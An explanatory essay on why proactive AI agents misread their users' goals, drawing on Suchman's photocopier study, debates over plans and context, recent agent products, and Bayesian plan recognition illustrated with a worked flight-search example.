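# Inferring a user's goals from observed situations: why proactive AI agents misread what people are doing

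## What a proactive agent observes and what it has to infer

A proactive agent is an AI system that starts helping without an explicit request. Most software, such as a search engine, a command line or an ordinary chatbot, stays idle until the user enters a request. This keeps the user in control, but the user also has to notice a need, put it into words and decide when to ask.

Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, calls such systems reactive and describes two stages, context-aware and predictive, between them and proactive systems. A context-aware phone silences its notifications during a meeting, usually by following a prewritten rule. A predictive system estimates where its user will be in an hour, or what the user will want there. Lee considers neither proactive, because a proactive system must also decide whether to act on a forecast. Attempts to build proactive systems predate language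 models. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip of the late 1990s, offered unrequested help with letters. Language models have made it much easier to build a system that reads someone's email and drafts a sensible next step.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. The lack of a request causes most of the difficulty. Even a carelessly worded request is evidence about what the person wants. Someone who types "cheapest flight to Lisbon, first week of May" has ruled out nearly every other goal they might have had. A proactive agent has to infer the same information from whatever it can observe.

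### Proactive assistants in late 2026

By early December 2026, three large AI companies had released assistants of this kind. OpenAI launched dots in late September and opened it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Each dot has its own cloud computer and can draw on the apps its user connects, out of more than 4,000 according to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Duet was still a research preview with a waitlist for paying US subscribers. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent that watches the user's connected apps, sends a brief each morning and otherwise writes only when something needs attention. The product page, *Claude Duet* (Anthropic), cites more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. Meta released Muse in September,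 and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, reported that it can connect to email, calendars and health information. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, also names Google's Gemini Spark (in beta), Microsoft's Autopilot and the start-up Instinct as competitors.

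These products work from both stated and inferred goals. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) reported at the launch that users can give a dot a goal and limit what it may do alone. This leaves the dot much less to infer. But Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes setting up a dot, giving it no further input and receiving notifications about things it had flagged. Ortiz had been a sceptic, but the notifications impressed her.

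In one of OpenAI's advertised examples of unrequested help, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot has to infer almost nothing about the user, since almost anyone would like the $300 back. Many everyday situations require more inference about what the person wants.

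### Three evenings of flights to Lisbon

Suppose an agent can observe its user's browser, and on three evenings the user compares flights to Lisbon. The user books nothing.

The browser could show the same pages whether the user is planning a holiday, checking the rough cost of Lisbon for a colleague who is going there, or passing the time with no plan to travel. A user planning a holiday would welcome an alert when the fare drops, and might also welcome a note of which weeks are free. One helping a colleague needs a single figure to pass on, not a list of hotels. One passing the time wants no help at all.

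A *cue* is a single thing the agent can observe, such as an open window, a click, a location or a heart rate. Here the cues are the searches, the route and the time of day. The *observed situation* is all the cues available to the agent at a given time, which some authors call the scene. *Situational meaning* is what the situation is to the person in it, including why they are doing what they do. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a conceptual model that separates scene, context and the factors behind behaviour. It gives the example of a living room, which can be "my home" to one person and somebody else's home to another. The furniture is the same for both, but they will behave differently in the room.

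The *goal* is the outcome the user is trying to bring about, at whatever level of detail matters for helping. Jung and colleagues point out that one stretch of behaviour has several correct descriptions: a person at a table is chewing, is picking up food with a spoon, and is having a meal. The same is true of the Lisbon searches. The conclusion "the user wants to compare fares" is right, or nearly right, in all three stories, but it isn't specific enough for an agent to decide whether to mention hotels. The conclusion only has to be specific enough to distinguish the cases that call for different help. An agent deciding only whether to offer a fare alert doesn't need to infer the reason for the holiday.

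The *interpretation gap* is the difference between what an agent can observe and what it would need to understand to know the user's goal. Sometimes more data would narrow it. A message from the colleague asking about fares, for example, would nearly close the gap. But a more detailed record of the same three evenings, even one that included every mouse movement, might still fit all three explanations. The size of the gap also depends on the case, and for the television it is close to zero.

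Some authors use "context" to mean recorded data and others use it to mean the user's own understanding, so the word can refer either to what an agent observes or to what it has to infer. Lee follows a widely used definition by the computer scientist Anind Dey, in which context is any information that describes the situation of a person, place or thing. Product pages tend to use the word in the same way; a dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory", according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Jung and colleagues reserve it for the meaning that the user gives to a situation. Connecting another app gives an agent more context in Dey's sense but may add none in the other sense, because the app might hold more cues without any more of what they mean to the user. The distinction is not strict, since Jung and colleagues also list time of day and heart rate among the components of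 context, and a watch can record both.

### The loop from observation to intervention

A proactive agent goes round the same loop many times a day: it observes, infers a goal, chooses whether and how far to intervene, and reads the reaction. Oh and colleagues put one turn of it into three short equations. The turn starts from $c_t$, the context at step $t$, in the recorded-data sense: past conversations, memory, calendar entries, the log of the three evenings. A function $\mathcal{R}$ condenses that record into $z_t$, a representation of the user and the surroundings that covers likely goals, attention, preferences, deadlines and the state of ongoing work:

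$$z_t = \mathcal{R}(c_t).$$

A policy $\pi_A$, the agent's rule for choosing what to do, then selects an action $a_t$, using both the representation and the underlying record:

$$a_t \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid z_t, c_t).$$

Finally $\mathcal{U}$ adds the action and any new observations $o_{t+1}$, including the user's feedback, to the record from which the next turn starts:

$$c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

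In the Lisbon case, the agent observes a few dated searches. In $\mathcal{R}$, it infers from "three searches, no booking" something like "probably planning a trip". Oh and colleagues ask designers to keep observed facts, such as an explicit delegation, separate from states the system has only inferred, such as attention or confidence. The equations show why this matters, because whatever the agent stores on one turn is part of its evidence on the next. If it stores "planning a trip" as a fact, it will build on that in later turns as though the user had said it.

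The agent then chooses an action. Oh and colleagues explicitly include doing nothing and deferring a piece of work until later among the options. If the agent does intervene, it also has to choose an *intervention depth*, meaning how far it goes, which ranges from only observing, through notifying and preparing, to carrying out an action. Oh and colleagues divide the active part of this range into three levels: preparing material without presenting it, suggesting something for the user to review, and executing without further confirmation.

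For the Lisbon flights the range might look like this:

| Depth | What the agent does | Cost if there is no holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Keeps the searches on record | Almost none, privacy aside |
| Prepare | Draws up a shortlist of fares and keeps it back | Some wasted computing |
| Notify or suggest | Sends the user a message about a cheap fare | A moment's attention, and perhaps some irritation |
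| Execute | Buys a ticket | The price of the ticket |

Every row involves the same mistaken guess, and only the consequences differ. Current products therefore limit how far an agent can act on its guesses. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that this unprompted research is read-only. Anthropic likewise has Duet check with its user before acting on their behalf. Such limits reduce the damage from misreadings but don't make them rarer, and a read-only agent still has to decide what to bring up. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), an otherwise enthusiastic account of testing Muse and dots, warns that too many nudges will annoy people into switching the service off, and that suggestions can seem creepy when they reveal how much it knows.

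The last part of the loop is the user's reaction. The user may open the fare alert, ignore it, swipe it away, or reply that the trip is a colleague's. Only the reply includes an explanation, so the agent has to interpret the other reactions as it would any other cue.

### Wrong goal, wrong execution, wrong moment

Unrequested help can go wrong in ways that look alike to an observer and need quite different repairs.

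If the agent sends hotel recommendations to somebody who was checking a price for a colleague, it has the wrong goal, and better hotels would not help. If the user really is planning a holiday but the agent tracks fares from the wrong airport, it has the right goal but has executed it badly. If the agent finds a good fare from the right airport but announces it while the user is giving a presentation, the goal and the work are fine but the timing is wrong.

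Pulse, a 2025 forerunner of dots, prepared suggestions from a user's conversations, memory and connected apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that users might get tips for a project they had already completed. This seems better described as bad timing than as a wrong goal, because the system had correctly inferred what the project was for but had no information that it was over. One could argue that the goal was wrong too, since nobody is still pursuing something they have finished.

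Oh and colleagues draw similar distinctions. They separate task capability (identifying a need and carrying out the work) from temporal allocation (choosing when to do the work and when to present it). There is some evidence that temporal allocation is a distinct ability. The researchers ran 23 combinations of a language model and a harness (the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and permissions) through simulated scenarios lasting several days. Task capability scores correlated only weakly with timing scores (r = 0.31), so an agent that was good at finding and doing useful work was not reliably good at choosing when to do it. These results don't separate wrong goals from poor execution, though, because both lower the task capability score.

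People also seem to weigh these failures differently. In a scenario-based study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that people often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent scheduled it for a period of inactivity, such as the night, even if the result needed correcting. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that people can prefer flawed work they have to correct later to an interruption.

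The same study found another kind of failure that the three labels don't quite cover. An agent can have the right goal, do the work well and choose a good moment, but still go too far, for instance by buying the Lisbon tickets when the user wanted a shortlist. Participants' trust fell sharply after a single mismatch in intervention depth, even when the task's outcome was correct, and returning to the preferred depth did not necessarily restore it.

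All of these can give the agent the same cue, a notification that the user swipes away. Suppose the user is planning a holiday, but the fare alert arrived during a meeting. An agent that treats the swipe as evidence about the user's goal will conclude that there is no trip and stop watching fares, abandoning a correct inference because of a badly timed message.

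## How the meaning of a situation differs from what can be observed

In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, studied a large photocopier with a built-in "expert help system". The system was meant to let people who had never seen the machine use it without training. Rather like a proactive agent, it registered what users did and displayed the next instruction without waiting for a question. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) analysed videotapes of first-time users trying to make copies with it. The report became a book in 1987 and influenced much of the later debate about what computers can know about their users' situations.

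A session began with questions on the screen, such as whether the original was bound and whether to copy both sides of each sheet. The system treated the answers as a statement of the user's goal and selected a matching plan, which was a fixed series of steps. Whenever a sensor registered a change, such as a closed cover or an emptied tray, the system checked the machine's state against the plan. It worked backwards from the last step until it found a condition the machine did not yet meet, then displayed the instruction for meeting it.

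This could work very well. One pair decided to redo a job at a reduced size while their document was still on the glass, and the system skipped the instructions for putting it there. It did so because the cover was closed, which the program treated as a sign that there was something under it. The system seemed to remember the first attempt, but it had no record of that attempt and could not detect the document.

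Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs. Two people sharing an unfamiliar job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so their talk revealed their reasoning without anyone asking them to think aloud. She then set out each recording in four columns. The first held the users' actions that the machine could not detect, including everything they said. The second held the actions it could detect. The third held the effects that the users could see, mostly changes on the display. The fourth held the design rationale, which was the designer's reason for the machine's response. The two middle columns show everything that passed between people and machine. Suchman found the misunderstandings by comparing the outer columns, which showed what the users thought they were doing and what the designer assumed they were doing.

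### Page two in the document handler

One pair wanted four copies of an unbound document with several pages. This copier took the whole stack at once, and the display carried an instruction to load all the originals. Earlier machines took one page at a time, and the pair, apparently going by past experience, loaded only the first page. In condensed form, the transcript runs like this:

| Not available to the machine | Available to the machine | Shown to the users | Design rationale |
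|---|---|---|---|
| The pair expect to copy page by page | A page goes into the document handler | An instruction to press Start | The originals are in, so printing can begin |
| One of them asks whether it has made four of the first page | Someone presses Start | Four copies and a message that the copies are made | The job is complete |
| She is moving on to page two | The original leaves the handler | An instruction to remove the copies | The user is clearing up |
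| She puts in page two and looks for confirmation | There is a document in the handler | An instruction to remove the original | The user still has to take the original out |

At this point the user and the machine were each waiting for the other. The user read out the instruction to remove the original and replied, reasonably, that she had moved it and put in the second page. The sensors registered only that there was a document in the handler, so they could not distinguish the second page from a first page that nobody had taken out.

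Suchman calls this a *garden path*, in which a user's misconception leads her to make a mistake and the machine's response hides the mistake from her. As far as the sensors could detect, loading a single page satisfied the instruction, so the display moved on to a new one, which the pair took as confirmation that they had done the right thing. The trouble came to light only several steps later, and Suchman notes that by then users find its source difficult or impossible to reconstruct.

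In a *false alarm*, a misconception leads the user to think she has made an error when she hasn't. Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier first had to make a single unbound master copy, so it delivered one sheet. Because they had asked for five, they thought something had gone wrong. "What do we do then?" one of them asked. She wanted a remedy, but the system could only display the next step of the procedure, which was going as planned.

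The garden path seems the more worrying of the two for a proactive agent, because every signal the agent receives is consistent with its mistake. Suppose the user who is checking Lisbon prices for a colleague opens a fare alert to see the price. That click fits "planning a trip", so the agent sends more alerts. The user opens one or two of those, which adds apparent evidence for the wrong reading.

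Well-timed help can mislead in the same way. In one recording, a user began to ask where a part of the copier was, and the display changed to a picture of that part before she had finished. The change depended only on how long the machine took to set its control panel, but it looked like an answer because it happened to coincide with her question.

### Plans, and whether people follow them

Suchman extended her conclusion from photocopiers to purposeful action in general. Many cognitive scientists of the time thought that acting purposefully meant carrying out a plan, so understanding what someone was doing meant recognising their plan. Suchman compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will also be looking at the terrain. A plan can be vague because the person following it will also be looking at their circumstances. On this view, known as *situated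 action*, people work out what to do as circumstances arise, and the plan is one of the things they draw on. An observer who knows only the plan therefore lacks much of what they need to understand the behaviour.

Her best-known example, from the 1987 book, is a canoeist who plans a route through rapids but abandons the plan once in the water and relies on skill. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, thought this was wrong about both canoeing and plans. (Herbert Simon was one of the founders of artificial intelligence.) In their account, a plan is a strategy for choosing each action based on current information, and a good plan for rapids includes ways of recovering when the canoe drifts off course. A canoeist who adjusts to the current is therefore still following the plan. They add that people who do dangerous things for a living, such as stunt performers, put nearly all their effort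 into planning.

If Vera and Simon are right, the copier had a crude plan and too few sensors, and improving both would have helped. Suchman partly anticipated this, accepting that a designer could add a test for whether the handler held more than one page. But a user may want to copy just one page, so the machine would also have needed a way to determine the document's length. Such a test would substitute for hearing the pair talk, which Suchman says is how observers knew what they intended.

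The situated view has its own weakness. In an otherwise admiring review of Suchman's book in *Book reviews*, Leudar agreed with her criticism of plans but found that she had not explained situated action itself, in particular how people act rationally without deliberating. Engineers therefore have a reason to distrust plans but little guidance on what to build.

Much of the debate was about what happens in people's heads when they act. Vera and Simon hold that goals and perceptions are symbols in memory, while Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accused them of a category error in how they related symbols inside the head to symbols outside it. The designer of a proactive agent doesn't need to settle this question. Even if an experienced driver's head does contain Vera and Simon's rule that if the road curves to the left, turn to the left, a passenger who sees the wheel turn still has to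 infer it. Vera and Simon also insist that there is no "curving road" on the driver's retina, and that turning the light into a description useful for driving takes elaborate processing. Their position gives some reason to think that a computer can represent what a situation means, but not that the sensor data will already contain that meaning.

### One action, several correct descriptions

What a driver does on a bend can correctly be described as following the road, turning the wheel, moving both arms or tensing certain muscles. Vera and Simon point out that a practised driver is usually aware only of following the road, but also becomes aware of the lower-level actions when something goes wrong.

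Jung and colleagues advise matching an intervention to the level at which the user is acting, and the example of the driver suggests that this level can change within seconds. Someone might spend most of an afternoon writing a report, but while they are trying to make the page numbers start at three, a suggestion about the report's argument would be unwelcome.

The copier gave its users the wrong instruction even though they had told it their goal, because that goal described the whole job and not the step they were on. One pair had made the unbound master copy of their document and gone on to the two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order, so they started again. They left the job description unchanged because they were still making two-sided copies of a bound document. The machine then instructed them to open the part that handles bound documents, although they already had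 an unbound master to copy from. One of them tried opening and closing it, hoping the machine would register that they had finished. Eventually they went back and changed their answer to "Is it bound?" to no.

Their first answer was true, but it described the whole task, and the machine needed a description of what was left to do. Suchman observes that a statement of intent belongs to a larger purpose and has smaller ones within it. A user who gives an agent the goal "plan a trip to Lisbon" could run into the same problem. The goal may stay accurate for three months while the user chooses dates, waits for a colleague to approve the leave and stops thinking about the trip.

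Even a complete record of behaviour would not remove the difficulty. Suchman illustrates this with an example borrowed from the philosophers John Searle and Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. When they leave the shop, the two lists are identical. Suppose instead that the man took pork chops and one of the lists says "bacon". If it is the detective's list, the detective can correct the error by changing the word. If it is the man's list, he has bought the wrong thing, and changing the word won't fix that.

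An activity log is like the list a detective makes while following a shopper. Every entry can be accurate without showing that the shopper bought pork chops by mistake. An agent that learns its user's tastes from the log will then treat the mistake as a preference and suggest more pork chops the next week. Suchman argues that an observer needs independent access to the shopper's own list, as well as a record of the shopping, to tell the two kinds of error apart.

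### Is context information, or something people do?

One response to Suchman's work was to give computers more information about the situation. By the 1990s researchers were building systems that could sense where a person was and who was nearby, and they had to decide what to sense. Dey (2001), in *Understanding and Using Context*, offered the broad definition of context that Lee and many others have since adopted, and applied it to an electronic guide for visitors to an indoor attraction. The presence of companions is context for this guide, because people travelling together may want to see different things from people travelling alone, but the weather is not, because it makes no difference indoors.

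The definition gives a developer a usable test, and Dey's software applied it. Small programs called widgets each collected one kind of information, and others called interpreters combined that information into a conclusion, such as that a meeting was taking place in a conference room. But the test depends on knowing what the visitor is doing. Suppose a family has come in to get out of the rain and will leave as soon as it stops. The weather then determines how long a tour they want, and a guide that ignores it will start them on the two-hour route.

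Dourish (2004), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, argues that cases of this kind are the normal ones. Dourish finds four assumptions behind the way system builders used the word "context", and rejects each of them:

| Assumption in system design | Dourish's alternative |
|---|---|
| Context is information that a system can store | Being context is a relation: something is relevant to a particular activity |
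| Designers can decide in advance what counts as context | What counts changes as the activity goes on |
| The same things count every time the activity takes place | Each occasion has its own context |
| An activity takes place within a context that is separate from it | The activity itself produces and maintains the context |

The last of these is the most radical, and Dourish illustrates it with two people talking about a book. At first, their location is just background. Then one of them says the place is too public and suggests moving, and the location becomes the subject of the conversation. The room itself hasn't changed, so a sensor there would detect nothing new.

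Dey is closer to this view than the table suggests. He says that nobody can list the important aspects of every situation, because they differ from one situation to the next, and that end users are best placed to adapt an application to their own needs. Kirsh (2001) takes a middle position in *The Context of Work*. Kirsh still aims to represent context but argues that recording who and what is in an office, where and when, captures only the surface, and that a useful account must cover people's concepts, the state of their tasks, their social relations and the local work culture.

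Dourish differs from both in his conclusion for design. He doubts that meaning can ever be taken out of the social world and encoded, and would rather have systems show what they are doing so that people can make the judgement. One of his examples is network security, where users need to know whether a connection is secure enough for the task at hand. This is sensible advice for a tool that somebody is already using, but it is harder to apply to a proactive agent, which has to form some view of the situation before its user turns to it.

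Systems built on language models rely less on some of the assumptions that Dourish criticized. A developer no longer has to decide in advance whether weather is relevant, since a model can use the forecast for the family sheltering from the rain and ignore it for an art student. This answers the objections to fixed lists fairly well. But the model still works from a record, and if nobody in the family has mentioned the rain, it has to guess that the rain is why they came in.

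### A model of scene, context and behaviour

Jung and colleagues try to accommodate both sides of this dispute by modeling what can be observed separately from what it means to the person. In their model, published in February 2026, the observable *Scene* consists of the people present, the movable objects, a background of fixed surfaces, and an activity, which they describe as a sequence of actions. *Context* is the meaning these things have for the person, and its five components cover space, time, the state of the body, individual characteristics, and social relations and culture. Depending on the context, the same hour can be a time for leisure or for sleep, and the same living room can be one's own or a friend's.

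A third compartment, *Human Behavior Factors*, covers what makes a person more or less likely to act. Motivation depends on the person's attitude to an action, whether they think they have the opportunity, and whether they believe they can do it. A trigger then turns motivation into behaviour. These factors are admittedly hard to observe directly.

They are still useful because they explain how someone can have a goal and do nothing about it. In the Lisbon example, the user may want the holiday very much but believe it is too expensive, or be waiting for a friend to name a date, so three evenings without a booking don't show that they don't want to go. In the model's terms, the user has the motivation but lacks an opportunity or a trigger.

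Jung and colleagues illustrate the whole model with a person who boards a bus after work and listens to music on a phone. The bus, the phone and the boarding belong to the scene. The context is that the working day is over and the person is highly stressed. Here, listening to music is an automatic behaviour that brings brief relief, and an agent that understood this would presumably leave the person alone.

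The example also shows that the boundary is hard to draw. The scene should contain only what an observer can identify objectively, yet it already includes the words "after work". A camera would record a person getting on a bus at ten past six. It is an interpretation that the person has been at work rather than visiting a hospital or looking for a job. Naming any activity involves the same problem, since "searching for flights", "planning a trip" and "killing time" can all describe the same sequence of clicks, and choosing one is already an interpretation. Jung and colleagues come close to saying this, since they also write that an activity varies with its meaning for the individual.

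Their list of context components is also odd if context is subjective meaning. It includes time of day, heart rate, noise, illumination, location and respiration, all of which instruments can measure.

A more workable reading, though not quite the one in the text, is that the scene is a measurement and the context is its significance to someone, rather than both being lists of things to sense. The same variable can then appear on both sides. A heart rate of 120 is a cue, and it may mean that the person is frightened or has just run for the bus. A watch records only the number, so the meaning has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong.

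Jung and colleagues describe the model as a lens for designers and derive five design principles from it, but they state that nobody has yet validated it empirically. So far there is no evidence that an agent built around the three compartments would read people better than one without them. In the bus example, Jung and colleagues specify that the passenger is stressed. An agent on the bus would have to infer this and rule out that the passenger was learning a song for choir practice.

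### When there is no goal to find yet

A user may not have a goal yet, although the discussion so far assumes one. Some people comparing flights to Lisbon have not decided anything, and looking at fares is part of how they will decide. If asked on the second evening whether they were planning a trip, they might honestly say they didn't know.

People often look for information because they understand a matter too poorly to say what they need. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* that designers of proactive systems have mostly overlooked this. The systems they review, whether they predict the user's next need, carry out long tasks alone or share the initiative with the user, all assume that the goal and the measure of success are already settled.

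The paper sorts these systems by the kinds of ignorance they can handle. A *known unknown* is a gap the user is aware of, such as the price of a flight. An *unknown known* is something the user knows but has not put into words, such as a dislike of early starts. An *unknown unknown* is a gap the user has not noticed. Kaur and colleagues find that none of the six families of systems fully handles unknown unknowns. They give partial credit only to those that clarify a task together with the user.

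Kaur and colleagues also argue that better estimates of uncertainty would not fix this. An agent may be 80 per cent confident that its user would prefer a hotel in the old town to one by the sea, and similar users may in fact prefer the old town 80 per cent of the time. But if the user has not decided to go, they do not yet need to choose a hotel. Kaur and colleagues call this "calibrated confidence" in a task that the system has framed wrongly or incompletely.

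An agent that intervenes at this stage may also help to create the goal it was trying to detect. Suchman writes that something similar happens in ordinary conversation, where other people's responses clarify our own intentions for us. An alert about a cheap fare on the third evening could turn someone who was only browsing into a traveller. The agent's log would then contain a prediction, an alert and a booking, which looks like a correct inference even though the user had no plan when the agent inferred one. Kaur and colleagues warn more generally that early action can change a situation in ways that remove the evidence of a mistake. A booking therefore doesn't show that the agent had read the user correctly, even if the traveller is delighted with it.

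It is uncertain how widely this applies, because the position paper argues from philosophy and a classification of earlier work and does not measure how often people lack a definite goal. The copier's users had one, since they could say how many copies they wanted. Even an undecided person often has a higher-level goal. Somebody wondering about Lisbon may want to find out whether they can afford the trip, and an agent could help by adding up the likely cost.

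Some unknown unknowns are easy to help with. If a user's passport expires before the travel dates they keep looking at, nearly any user would want to know, and the agent needs little insight into their motives. It is harder to help when the explanations the agent considers also leave out what the user has missed. Someone may keep looking at Lisbon because they half want to leave their job and have not admitted it to themselves. An agent that considers only a holiday, an errand or idle browsing would divide its confidence among those three and be wrong whichever it chose.

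### What an agent that can hear and read would have caught

In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, the text of a 1986 talk, Suchman (2021) compares the limited access that the copier she studied had to its users' actions to a view through a pinhole. Her own richest source was what the users said, followed by what she could see them do.

A current agent can have both. It can transcribe speech, interpret video, read a screen and keep a long history, which would probably have been enough to prevent the copier's worst failures. Anyone who knows how the machine works could recognize the garden path from the remark about having made four of the first page. "We only got one" reveals the false alarm. A record of the earlier run would have shown that the pair with the bound document already had their master copy. Vera and Simon look largely right about these cases, because more information and a better model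 of the task would have prevented the failures.

But Suchman had advantages that a proactive agent usually lacks. She had set the tasks, so she knew what each pair was trying to produce and had to infer only how they understood the steps. She could replay the tapes knowing how each episode ended. She had also encouraged people to come in pairs, which gave her a lot of talk to analyse. A person alone at a browser in the evening says nothing, so a microphone would not help explain the three Lisbon searches.

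Speech needs interpreting as well. An agent that hears its user tell a friend "we should go to Lisbon some time" must still work out whether the user was making a plan or being polite. The question "what do we do then?" at the copier makes sense only to a listener who knows that the pair expected five copies and got one.

A system that interprets cues more fluently than the copier poses a new risk, because it can produce a plausible explanation for almost any set of cues. People do this too. Suchman's 1985 report describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone they believed was a counsellor. The answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in them. When one answer contradicted another, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose.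 Their explanations fitted every answer, even though the answers contained no advice. An agent's account of its user should be treated with the same caution, because it can also fit every cue and still be wrong.

A fluent message can also hide a misreading from the user. When the pair with the unbound document looked at the display for confirmation, it showed only that the copies had been made, which was true both of the job as they understood it and of the job as the machine represented it. In her talk, Suchman recalls a remark by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s. He said that ELIZA had worked largely by concealing its lack of understanding, and that a program meant to get useful corrections from people would have to reveal its misunderstandings to them. "Lisbon fares are down this week" can conceal a misunderstanding in the same way, because it suits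 the holidaymaker, the helpful colleague and the idle browser equally well and gives none of them a reason to reply. "Fares for your holiday in Lisbon are down" would give the colleague and the browser something to correct.

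## How far observation can settle what the goal is

Researchers call inferring someone's goal from their actions *plan recognition*. Sometimes the person tries to make the goal obvious, as when a diner catches a waiter's eye and lifts an empty glass to ask for another drink. In *keyhole* recognition, the person is going about a task without trying to show the observer its goal, as if watched through a keyhole.

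A proactive agent nearly always observes actions that its user chose because they were useful, not to reveal their goal. A useful action may serve several goals equally well. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which is a step towards both a frittata and a soufflé.

Early plan-recognition programs mostly relied on logic, and looked for goals that the observed actions were necessary or sufficient to achieve. Logic can rule out a goal that the actions could not serve. But three evenings of looking at flights to Lisbon are consistent with planning a holiday, checking a price for a colleague and passing the time, so logic rules out none of them. Later systems used probabilities instead. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Proactive Assistant Agents* (Oh, Meneguzzi and Sycara, 2014), for example,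 describes an assistant that predicts what overloaded emergency and military planners will do next, so that it can take over some of the work.

### Bayes' rule for goals

To compare the three explanations, an agent needs to know how probable each goal was beforehand, and how probable the searches would be if the user had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(g\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(o\mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

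Here $g$ is one candidate goal and $o$ is what the agent has observed. $P(g)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the latest observations. $P(o\mid g)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observations if the user had that goal. $P(g\mid o)$ is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the observations. Dividing by the sum over every goal $g'$ on the agent's list makes the posteriors add up to one.

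With invented but plausible numbers, the Lisbon case might look like this:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of three evenings of searches and no booking | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 65% |
| Checking a price for a colleague | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 9% |
| Passing the time | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 26% |

A holiday was half as probable as idle browsing at the start, but it is now the best guess. An agent that acted on that guess would still be wrong about one time in three.

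Now suppose the user has no leave left this year, so that the priors are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The same searches then give 19 per cent for a holiday and 65 per cent for idle browsing, which changes the agent's best guess. If the agent doesn't know about the leave, it won't find out by watching the browser more closely.

### Twenty weak cues and one telling fact

Odds are easier to work with when there are only two goals to compare. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that evidence under one goal divided by its probability under the other.

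Suppose an agent collects twenty cues that each favour a holiday over an errand by 1.05 to 1. The user searches a little later in the evening than people on errands tend to, scrolls a little more slowly, and so on. If the cues are independent given the goal, together they multiply the odds by $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7. Starting from even odds, the agent would then put the probability of a holiday at about 73 per cent.

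A single telling fact can shift the probabilities far more than a weak cue. A message from the colleague asking what the flights cost might be twenty times as probable if the user is checking for the colleague as it is otherwise. It would raise the colleague's probability in the table above from 9 per cent to 66 per cent, a change that would take more than sixty of the weak cues to match. A friend who overheard one remark can therefore be better able to infer the user's goal than an agent with a great deal of data.

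The multiplication also goes badly wrong when the cues are not independent. Suppose the agent takes twenty screenshots of the same page of fares within a minute, and each, taken alone, favours a holiday by 1.2 to 1. If the agent starts at even odds and treats the screenshots as independent, it multiplies those odds by $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, and gets a 97 per cent probability of a holiday. But once it has the first screenshot, the other nineteen are almost certain to look the same whatever the user is doing, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. Together, the twenty screenshots support odds of about 1.2 to 1, or 55 per cent.

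Counting identical screenshots as separate evidence is an obvious mistake, but copies of the same event can be harder to recognize. For example, a user looks at a fare, the airline emails a reminder about the search, and a shopping app shows the route under recent interests. An agent connected to all three has one piece of evidence that looks like three. To avoid this problem, the table counts the three evenings as a single observation, because someone who searched on Monday is more likely to search again on Tuesday for many reasons.

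### Inverse planning

The likelihoods have to come from somewhere. A developer could count how often people with each goal behave in each way, but this takes a great deal of data and gives no answer for a situation that nobody has recorded. *Inverse planning* derives them instead from the assumption that people choose actions that serve their goals reasonably well. In a standard form of this assumption, which Baker and colleagues use,

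$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)}.$$

The person is in situation $s$, has goal $g$ and takes action $a$. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of that action for that goal, which is higher when the goal takes less effort to reach after starting this way. The sum covers every action $a'$ the person could have taken. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the best action. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come to choose the best action almost every time. The agent calculates this probability for each action it has observed, multiplies the results to get a likelihood for each goal, and puts the likelihoods into Bayes' rule.

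Suppose the Lisbon user has a fare on the screen and can either go on to choose a seat or close the tab. For someone planning a holiday, going on takes one unit of effort and closing the tab takes two, because they will have to find the flight again. For someone on an errand to check a price, going on takes two units and closing the tab takes one, because they already have their figure. If the user closes the tab, the likelihood ratio in favour of the errand is $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ reflects how decisive the agent assumes the user to be. If $\beta$ is 1, the closed tab multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as the twenty weak cues did together. If $\beta$ is 3, it multiplies them by about 20, as the colleague's message did. An agent that sets $\beta$ too high for a user who dithers over every purchase will therefore read too much into a closed tab.

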